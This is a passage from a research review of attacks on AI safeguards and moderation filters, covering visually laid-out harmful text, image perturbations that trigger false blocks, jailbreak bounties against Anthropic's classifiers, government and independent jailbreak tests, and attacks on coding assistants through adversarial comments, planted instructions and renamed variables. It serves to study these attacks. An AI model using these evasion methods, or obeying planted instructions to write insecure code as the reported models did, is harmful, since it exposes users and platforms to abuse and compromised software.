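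Becker and colleagues found a similar divide when they asked nine language models to write about 34 identity groups, with and without known jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts in 1,836 attempts each, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253. Refusals by the best-guarded models make an attack only slightly harder as long as capable open models will produce the same content.

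### Did the rewrites stay readable?

The judge saw the original post beside each rewrite, which made a disguise much easier to decode than it would be for a reader on the platform, who sees only the rewrite. The pass mark of 0.5 was also low. It corresponds to 3 on a five-point scale, and for hidden contact details, the judge's instructions give a 3 to details that are mostly complete but take a lot of reasoning to recover. Perhaps only a determined buyer would decode such a post.

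Jian and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with human judgments on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. People found that the harmful meaning still came through in 228 (83.8%) of the 272 rewrites the judge had rated readable, and in 128 (77.1%) of the 166 it had rejected. The rating therefore did little to separate readable rewrites from unreadable ones.

By human judgement, the success rate is probably somewhere between about 67% and 82%, compared with the reported 80.3%. The lower figure assumes that people would confirm 83.8% of the counted successes. The upper figure also includes some of the other 19.7% of rewrites, which had either failed moderation or passed with a low rating. If they had all passed, people would have recognised 77.1% of them. Jian and colleagues call their rate a conservative lower bound because the judge rejected so many rewrites that people understood,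 but their numbers don't guarantee that. Even 67% is still far above 38.4%. The estimate is rough because it applies one check, pooled over 13 models, to the seven leading ones.

### Text laid out for human eyes

Yang and colleagues hid short harmful sentences inside favourable reviews of hotels, films and other products, using spacing, emphasis and arrangement on the page to make the harmful words stand out. A reader notices the pattern, but a filter usually receives a sequence of words, most of which belong to the favourable review.

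The researchers began with 108 combinations of visual cues. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one in which the harmful content was easier to recognise. In the second, 250 people looked at texts made with the 21 best combinations and typed out any harmful words they found. After the researchers checked the answers by hand, recognition ranged from 72% to 92% and averaged 80%.

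The table shows the results of submitting each text only once, using the combination that people recognised 92% of the time. Each range covers five categories of harm: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults.

| Filter | Plain harmful texts detected | Altered texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45–75% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75–98% | 0% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65–97% | 0% |
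| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75–100% | 0–1.5% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2.3–4.4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–4.5% |
| Perspective API | 62–94% | 0.9–5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 6.8–11.8% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 11.6–16.7% |

Filters that caught more of the plain texts did not reliably catch more of the altered ones. Azure was among the weaker filters on plain text and the best on altered text, while Llama Guard 3 caught most of the plain texts but none of the altered ones. In a separate test, four older BERT-type classifiers detected 60% to 69% of the plain texts and 15% to 20% of the altered ones. They held up better under this attack than most of the larger systems, perhaps because they react more to individual offensive words and less to the overall meaning of a passage.

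Yang and colleagues report detection below 1% and recognition above 86% with up to three submissions. They also found that changing the thresholds of Azure and Perspective gave little protection before it badly reduced the filters' accuracy on a balanced mix of harmless and harmful texts.

Mixing harmful words into harmless text was enough to evade Perspective about 70% of the time, even without visual cues. Adding cues such as highlighting raised this to 99%. The increase is hard to explain if the filter never receives the formatting. The arrangement of the words, or the way the test encoded the formatting, may account for some of the increase.

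The 92% figure comes from participants who knew they were looking for harmful content, and someone scrolling through reviews would presumably notice less. The participants weren't just guessing, however. When Yang and colleagues showed similar groups only harmless texts, people reported harm in about 3% of judgements. The tests used the filters' programming interfaces rather than live platforms, which differ in the formatting they allow. On a site that permits only plain text, the attacker would lose most of the cues, though Yang and colleagues estimate that a version using only capital letters would still reach about 80% of readers.

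A platform could respond by checking a screenshot of the post, which would give the filter the same cues as the reader. That would cost more, and image models have their own weaknesses. Yang and colleagues recommend training the filter to ignore such changes to the text. This requires access to the model's parameters, which customers who rent a filter from Amazon or Microsoft don't have.

### Attacks that filters resist better

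Older attacks on text are much less effective. Yang and colleagues tested three of them, which misspell words or replace characters and words, on 13 filters using the same harmful sentences. Evasion rates ranged from 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62.6% for ShieldGemma 2B, Google's smallest model built for content moderation.

Even these rates overstate the attacks' effect, because they include sentences that the filters would have missed anyway. ShieldGemma 9B missed 25% to 55% of the plain sentences, depending on the category, and the older attacks evaded it about 38% of the time. GPT-4o missed 0% to 11% of the plain sentences, and the attacks evaded it 8% to 10% of the time. Modern language models can usually understand misspelled words, so this class of rewriting is now much less effective against the stronger filters.

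OpenAI's moderation filters also show signs of slow progress between versions. Becker and colleagues repeated *HateBench*, a 2025 study of how well filters detect hateful text written by language models, and found that omni-moderation resisted its attacks slightly better than the older text-moderation. One of these attacks alters a text until the filter passes it. Another, a transfer attack, uses a copy of the filter trained on the filter's own answers. Becker and colleagues confirmed the study's main findings but concluded that biased datasets had slightly inflated them.

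They couldn't label all of their texts by hand, so they relied on GPT-5-mini, which agreed with people on 86.4% of the original study's texts. Most of the disagreements were harmless texts that it called hateful, so a small difference between two filters could partly be due to labeling errors. The improvement doesn't extend to every class of rewriting, since omni-moderation detected at most 2.9% of the texts that Yang and colleagues had laid out for human readers.

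Some of the weakness in small classifiers seems to lie in a few attention heads, the components that determine which words in a text influence one another. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used projected gradient descent to attack classifiers based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa, and also tested Llama Guard 2. It then intervened on individual heads. A single head accounted for up to 70.4 percentage points of recovered accuracy in one RoBERTa classifier and 37.3 points in Llama Guard 2. Such a repair requires few resources, but an attacker who knew of it could search for texts that exploit other heads. The classifiers' vulnerability also varied widely with the demographic group that a text was about, so a good average can hide poor protection for some groups.

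### Harmless pictures that filters block

An attacker can also make a filter block harmless content. For example, a company could try to hurt a rival photo-editing service by slightly altering pictures of pets and landscapes and posting them on free image sites. When people downloaded the pictures and uploaded them to the rival's service, its filter would mistakenly detect violent or sexual content, and the service would refuse to edit them.

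*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a denial-of-service attack. It uses the safety check to turn customers away, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a service until it has no capacity left. The service may also penalise people who have done nothing wrong. If complaints pile up, the operator may loosen the filter or switch it off, which would let harmful pictures through. A filter tuned only to miss as few harmful pictures as possible is especially vulnerable, because nobody has tested how easily an attacker can trigger false alarms.

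The attacker controls the picture but not the request that a user will type with it. An older method, MLLM-Refusal, adjusts the picture until the filter answers "unsafe" to a fixed set of sample requests. Shi and colleagues added a second goal, which is to make the picture's features resemble those of many genuinely harmful pictures:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log P(\text{unsafe}\mid x+\delta,\,T)-\lambda\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\frac{\cos\left(f(x+\delta),\,z_j\right)}{\tau}\right)$$

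Here $x$ is the harmless picture, $\delta$ the perturbation and $T$ a sample request. The function $f$ is the filter's image encoder, and $z_j$ holds the features of harmful picture $j$. The cosine measures how similar two sets of features are. A small $\tau$ gives the most similar harmful pictures more weight, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Using more harmful pictures raised the success rate from 38% with one to 85% with 100.

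The table gives the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an open filter from Meta, on everyday photographs from the TextVQA collection, with a limit of 8/255.

| Requests sent with the picture | MLLM-Refusal | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Sample requests used to craft it | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Ten generic questions | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| Realistic requests written for each picture | 64.3% | 78.4% |

Both methods would have scored over 95% in a test that reused the sample requests, which would have hidden most of the difference between them. The bottom row is the most relevant to a real attack. On three other open filters, the new method succeeded with 70.4% to 80.6% of realistic requests. An attacker could also choose which label the filter gave. With a limit of 16/255, Llama Guard labelled harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time when the attacker aimed for that label, and as sex-related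 crime 79.8% of the time when the attacker aimed for that one.

These tests were designed so that the filters would give almost no false warnings without the attack. Shi and colleagues kept only photographs that Llama Guard classified as safe, and they replaced any request that triggered a warning when paired with the unaltered photograph. The attack therefore clearly caused the errors, but the tests don't measure how often the filters block ordinary users by mistake.

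The attack requires the filter's parameters, which limits it to services that use an open filter and to attackers who know which one. Pictures made against one filter fooled the others at most 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a company that wants to harm a rival without disturbing its own filter. The low transfer rate also helps protect services that keep their filter secret, but this protection may not last. Jia and colleagues got perturbed pictures to transfer to commercial models by crafting them against five encoders at once, and the same approach might work on filters.

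Cleaning the pictures first gives only partial protection. In the test with realistic requests, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%.

Some platforms moderate text with a language model that makes a first judgement and revises it after comments from a reviewer. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) found that made-up reviewer comments could reverse correct judgements, so that the model cleared hateful posts and flagged harmless ones. The attacker only has to get a false comment into the material the model reads with the post, and doesn't have to alter the post itself.

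## Outside testing of the filters around generative AI products

A platform's filter checks what people post, but a company that sells access to a generative model has to check both the user's request and the model's reply. The company can test these filters itself, but outsiders with a reason to break them often find weaknesses that its staff missed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed results from such tests.

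### How the filters work

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built both by fine-tuning language models. They started from a "constitution", a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content on acquiring restricted chemicals.

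A model without safety training then writes both permitted and prohibited requests and answers. Software translates, rephrases and disguises these examples, and a language model generates further attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless requests from contractors so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry. When a new danger appears, the company can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

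Users expect an answer to appear word by word, so the output classifier can't wait until the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. One version of the training uses the highest estimate so far, because the service can't reverse a decision to stop:

$$p_t=\max_{s\le t}\,\sigma(z_s)$$

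Here $z_s$ is the classifier's raw score at token $s$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. Such a filter is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long answer, for the same reason that an attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated tries.

A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. A larger classifier can block more of the harmful answers and fewer of the harmless ones, but it uses more computing power on every message, including the vast majority that don't need checking.

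### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field and draw out detailed answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing leading models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers, so a jailbreak that produced only one would help much less.

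Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of expected details. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

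Nobody got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and nobody got more than six answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's. One report looked like a full success only because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer, an error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic therefore trained new classifiers, which refused more than 95% of attacks that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the first paper doesn't show that a single system both withstood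 that testing and kept these increases small.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, retested a system of the older design and found it weaker than the first bounty had suggested. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got all the target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, after an average of 27 hours of work. One reason was that the output classifier read each answer without the request, and some answers look harmless on their own. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the two together.

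Evading the filters often made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so Anthropic added a cheap first stage that decides which exchanges need a closer look. Suppose the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. In the first two-stage system, a classifier about a third of that size read everything and sent on about 10%, for a cost of roughly $0.33+0.10=0.43$. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer:

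$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b$$

The vector $\psi_t$ holds the model's internal activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise too many false alarms, so the training averages the score over 16 tokens. If one token scores +6 and the other 15 score −4, the average is about −3.4. That gives an estimated probability of harm of 3%, compared with 99.8% for the first token alone.

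The training labels cause another difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange, and an exchange that ends badly may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position in the text its own weight in the training loss:

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_s\exp(\bar z_s)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position that scores +2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4, so the probe pays little penalty for treating the harmless opening as harmless. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as the much more expensive main classifier. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system combines the probe's score with the main classifier's.

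The table compares the results of human attacks on the four systems. A bypass is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded system would give.

| System | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
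| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The ranking by robustness is much less certain because it rests on very few bypasses. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been as weak as the two-stage system, the chance of one or none would have been about 48%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms partway through.

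Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate, 0.05% of queries, with the 0.38% in the first paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the share of queries wrongly refused must be lower. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably get more refusals than the average user.

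Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that gets all eight questions answered. The one high-risk bypass must have worked on six or seven questions, so it would count as universal under the definition they give elsewhere in the paper, which requires only a majority.

### What a bounty can and can't measure

One successful report proves that a bypass exists, and the time spent finding it gives a rough estimate of the effort required. The one high-risk bypass of the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. If nobody succeeds, that shows only that these testers didn't find a bypass with the time and money they had. The bounty on the two-stage system produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated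 tools and a lot of effort.

Bounty results are very weak evidence of how often ordinary misusers succeed. The participants averaged about 114 attempts per hour, or one every half minute, so most attempts were presumably small steps in a search for a bypass. A misuser without their skills might never find one, while someone who copies a published attack might succeed on the first try. Some misusers may also need only one answer, and participants in the first bounty did extract some harmful information. A provider could look for misuse in its own records, but its filters are most likely to have missed the successful attacks.

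### Tests by governments and independent groups

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. Its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

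In its most striking comparison, the UK AI Security Institute found that experts needed 40 times as much time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one kind of request, and the institute limits its claim of rising effort to certain models and categories.

Later results on requests for help with cyberattacks are less encouraging. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

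AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours. Penligent, a security vendor, reports this citing OpenAI's documentation and notes that the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the system.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four developers' models under identical conditions on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model of that family. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to jailbreak. An attacker who can choose among models will probably choose one that is cheap to jailbreak,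 as long as it is capable enough for the task.

The two results for GPT-5.6 may look contradictory, but AISI's testers had inside knowledge and attacked versions from before the launch.

### Image generators

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check on the request before it reaches the image model, a second check on text and uploaded pictures, and a final check on the finished image before the user sees it.

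White Circle, a security company, tested several such products with an automated attack. The table gives the results from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) for nudity, which all the products prohibit.

| Model | Success according to an automatic judge | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.1% | 3.3% |

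Each request produced three images, and an attack counted as successful if at least one broke the rules. The share of violating images could therefore be as low as a third of the confirmed rate, or 4.4% for DALL·E 3. Members of the research team confirmed the violations, and they seem to have reviewed only images that the judge had flagged. In a separate check, the judge missed 9% to 30% of violations on these models, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

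Even so, human review makes these figures more credible than most earlier ones. Previous papers had reported success rates of 31% and 86% against DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran the method behind the 31%, its own detector counted a success on 17 of 33 requests, but the stricter judge found only 3 violating images in 990. NudeNet, a widely used detector, caught 5% to 24% of the violations that people had identified. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their reruns may not have reproduced the earlier methods at full strength. They also had a rival method to promote.

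Some other categories were easier targets than nudity. After a correction for the judge's false positives, the attack on GPT-Image-2 succeeded for 19.1% of requests for graphic violence and 31.0% of requests for hateful images. On Nano Banana 2, it succeeded for 47.0% of requests for images of self-injury. People agreed less about what counts as a violation in these categories, so these rates are rougher estimates.

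Press reports added worse results for newer models. EURweb gives 20.7% for Google's Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% for its predecessor, and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3%. The two older figures match the preprint, which has no results for the newer models. White Circle tested those afterwards, according to the Swiss news site Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. Infobae reported a 13% success rate for OpenAI's image generators in general, but that figure is for DALL·E 3, a 2023 model.

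If White Circle used about 500 requests per model, as in the preprint, the increases are too large to be sampling error. But finding effective attacks also involves luck, so one search might have gone better than another. White Circle suggests that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that developers may have prioritized new abilities over safeguards. Watson notes that neither explanation has been proven.

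OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. On a fixed set of requests designed to produce sexual images, the share that got an unsafe image past the filters fell from 2.07% for the previous version to 1.04% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. These percentages fit a set of 193 requests, which would mean a fall from four unsafe images to two, and the difference is not statistically significant. Both companies could be right, because OpenAI gave the old and new models the same requests, while White Circle searched for attacks that worked on each one. A model can block more requests from a fixed list and still be easier to break when testers search for new attacks.

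## Experiments on code completion and coding assistants

An attacker who targets a coding assistant has to make its code insecure without the programmer noticing. The effect of an attack is hard to measure because assistants often write insecure code even without one.

### Insecure code without an attacker

Most flaws in these experiments are ordinary programming mistakes. Each of these two lines of Python looks up a support ticket by the number that a visitor has typed into a website:

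```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = '" + ticket_id + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", (ticket_id,))
```

The first line joins the visitor's text to the command, which allows SQL injection. The second line prevents this by using a placeholder (the question mark) and sending the visitor's text separately. Both lines find the right ticket when the visitor types an ordinary number, so a programmer who checks only that the program works won't notice the difference.

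In 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) on 200 programming tasks. Checkmarx, an application security company, funded the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but that only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to expose. Checkmarx's own page, *The Weather Report*, gives 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which would make the overall share slightly lower.

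Checkmarx is a security vendor and benefits from alarming results, so an academic benchmark is a useful check. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to real open-source projects. It is one of the two benchmarks that Kabanov used. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent program, solved 11.8% of the 186 tasks both correctly and securely. Among solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure. These percentages fit 106 working solutions, 22 of them secure. Endor Labs, another security vendor, reports in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that about 83% of the code that leading agents wrote for a 200-task version of SusVibes had flaws.

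Other tests give lower rates. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), also a vendor's report, found that about 56% of generated code passed its security checks in summer 2026, compared with 55% in the first edition. GPT-5.5 reached 68%, while six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%.

All these tests use tasks in which a known mistake is easy to make. On mostly ordinary programming tasks, *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) found flaws in only 1.7% to 5.1% of the code from ten small open models. The same attack can therefore appear to have a large or small effect, depending on which baseline a study subtracts.

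In Kabanov's study, instructing the models to follow security best practice raised the share of secure, working answers on the repository tasks by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Asking the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring a written analysis of possible threats before the code raised the share to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These extra steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases, the model's plan included the right defence but its code did not.

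### An attacker who controls every request

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how an attack can make generated code less secure. The attack, INSEC, targets code completion engines, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types. The programmer installs a malicious plug-in for the code editor, which adds the same short comment to every request, on the line above where the new code will go. The programmer never sees the comment.

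A request consists of the code before the gap, $p$, and the code after it, $s$. The engine $G$ returns a completion $c$, and the finished program is $p+c+s$. The attacker looks for the comment $\sigma$ that makes flawed completions most common:

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(p,s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim G(p+\sigma,\,s)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}(p+c+s)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}$ is 1 if the finished program has the flaw and 0 if not.

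INSEC searches for effective comments by mutation and selection, which requires no gradients. It starts with several kinds of comment, some random and others related to the flaw. One kind falsely implies that the program has already made the visitor's input safe. In each round, the search replaces random tokens in the candidates, tests the old and new versions on a few tasks, and keeps the 20 that cause the most flaws. Most of the final comments are five tokens long and make little sense to a person.

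For one flaw, a starting comment made GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct write insecure code 65% of the time, and the search raised this to 96%. For another flaw, on the open model StarCoder-3B, the rate rose from at most 14% with the starting comments to 63% with the final one.

Jenko and colleagues tested 16 CWEs in five programming languages. They wrote or collected 12 tasks for each CWE and used four for the search, four for tuning the method and four for the final test. Each engine completed each test task 100 times. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, then checked the completions for the specific flaw associated with the task. When the researchers checked 50 results by hand, CodeQL's reports of flaws were 98% accurate.

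The attack raised the rate of flawed code on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 22% to 73%. Comments developed on the small open models StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised it to 55% and 59%. An attacker could therefore get about two thirds to three quarters of the increase without querying the target during the search. Searching directly on the target cost at most $5.80 per CWE.

Jenko and colleagues also used separate tasks to measure how much the comment reduced the share of completions that passed functional tests. The share barely fell for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. For the worst-affected engine, it fell by less than 22% of its usual value, and larger versions of one open model showed smaller drops than smaller versions. A programmer with a better engine would thus have less reason to suspect that something was wrong.

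The tests used targets that are now old, including Copilot as it was in June 2024 and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which was the most capable OpenAI model that still offered this kind of completion. The final test drew its 6,400 completions per engine from only 64 different tasks, which limits how well the results generalize to new tasks. INSEC normally uses a separate comment for each CWE, so the attacker has to guess which kind of flaw is likely in the victim's project. Combining the comments for all 16 CWEs still nearly doubled the rate of flawed code, but made more of the code fail.

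The 73% figure also depends on the attacker already controlling the programmer's requests. A plug-in that can rewrite another extension can run commands with the programmer's privileges, so it could steal files or edit the code directly. INSEC helps such an attacker avoid notice, because the programmer accepts the flaw as an ordinary suggestion, and the flaw stays in the project after someone removes the plug-in.

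### An attacker who plants an instruction

Many people can put text where an assistant will read it, for example in a forum answer, a software library or a shared project. In *MaPPing Your Model*, Heibel and Lowd (2024) tested what happens when such text contains a plain instruction of under 500 characters, which they call a malicious programming prompt (MaPP). They tested seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

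One experiment used three actions that fit almost any program: setting a fixed seed for a random number generator, printing system information and gradually using up the computer's memory. Five of the seven models included each action more than 95% of the time, and the stronger models' code still mostly passed its tests. Heibel and Lowd then tried instructions to introduce specific CWEs in 16 scenarios, with one answer per model in each. Every model wrote the flaw in at least 75% of the scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all 16.

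The models that did best on the programming tasks were also the best at following the malicious instructions. This is not very surprising, because Heibel and Lowd put the instruction in the user's own message, just before the task. The models had no sign that it came from someone else, and printing system information is a reasonable request from a programmer.

An attacker may prefer a method less obvious than an explicit instruction, such as a hint or an example of flawed code. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) compared all three, and the table shows how often each produced a flaw.

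| Planted text | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit insecure instruction | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Hint that security matters less here | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Example of flawed code | 20% | 20.4% | 75% | 10% |

GPT-4 followed explicit instructions but was much less affected by hints and examples. Planted text succeeded 62.1% of the time when it was 10 to 50 tokens before the code to be written, compared with 22.7% when it was at least 300 tokens away. The experiment limited the context to 512 tokens, while a real assistant may read thousands, so planted text might often be too far away to work as well.

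Across 2,800 trials, Del Orbe and colleagues report that the share of flawed code rose from 3.5% to 37.4%. The size of this increase is doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The headline rate for GPT-4 under attack is 40%, but the three attack rates in the table average 33%. These should match, since each attack had the same number of trials. A breakdown by type of flaw averages only about 25% across all four models. The models also date from December 2024 or earlier, so the study is stronger evidence that explicit instructions work best than it is of how often they would succeed today.

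Munir and colleagues ran the largest test of planted comments. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 700 partly written web programs, each containing a comment with an insecure instruction. A completion counted as flawed if any of five detectors found a weakness of at least medium severity. The models wrote flawed code in 77.4% to 92.3% of cases, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 mostly ordinary tasks.

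The result doesn't depend on the detector that matched known patterns of flawed code. Without it, the attack rate was still about 62% to 79% for eight models and 46% to 54% for the other two. The result also doesn't seem to come from training models to follow instructions. In three pairs of models that differed only in their later training, the version without instruction training wrote flawed code slightly more often.

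However, the comments can't account for the whole gap of 74 to 88 percentage points between the two conditions, because the conditions used different tasks. In every attacked program, a visitor's input reached a sensitive operation such as a database query. Most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to make such a mistake. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an older study in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions for security-related tasks had flaws even without an attacker. If the ten models had a 40% baseline on the attacked programs, the comments would have added only 37 to 52 points.

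The wording of the request also helped the attack, because it told the model to complete every part of the program marked by a certain kind of comment, and the planted instruction was such a comment. The comment was also the main description of what the code should do, so a model that ignored it would have had little to work from. In one example, the requested code runs an operating-system command chosen by the visitor, which is hard to do safely. The experiment therefore shows that small models will write insecure code when a comment instructs them to. It provides much less evidence about whether they would follow a stranger's comment instead of a programmer's request.

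Munir and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model, refused a direct request for one kind of insecure code but wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in unfinished code. They give this as a single example and did not measure how often it happens. They tested no commercial assistants.

### An attacker who only renames things

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no instructions. The attacker renames variables and functions in shared code, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The change looks harmless to a reviewer, but an assistant that reads the renamed code as context may write the next function differently. The attacker needs permission to change the shared project, and must predict which code the assistant will read and test the attack beforehand on the same model. Štorek and colleagues examined seven major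 coding assistants. All of them gathered context automatically, and none let programmers view, limit or log it.

The search for a useful set of names relies on the model's confidence in its answer, which the attacker can calculate if the provider reveals the probability of each token:

$$\alpha(c)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p\left(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the input, $y$ is the answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The search tries renames one at a time, records how much each lowers the model's confidence, and then combines them, starting with the most effective. Štorek and colleagues found that combining two renames that each lower confidence usually lowers it further.

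The experiment tested whether the attack could turn a correct answer into code that still worked but had a security flaw. The model received three solved problems from the same collection as context, to imitate an assistant. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Correct answers turned into flawed but working code | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 66.7% | 2,984 |
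| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 23.1% | 5,839 |

The attacker gets thousands of tries at each task in this test but could commit only one version to a real project, where the victim's request and context might differ from those the attacker prepared for. The test is also small. Without an attack, the models got 36% to 52% of the tasks right, which is consistent with a set of 25 tasks and would leave only 9 to 13 correct answers per model to attack.

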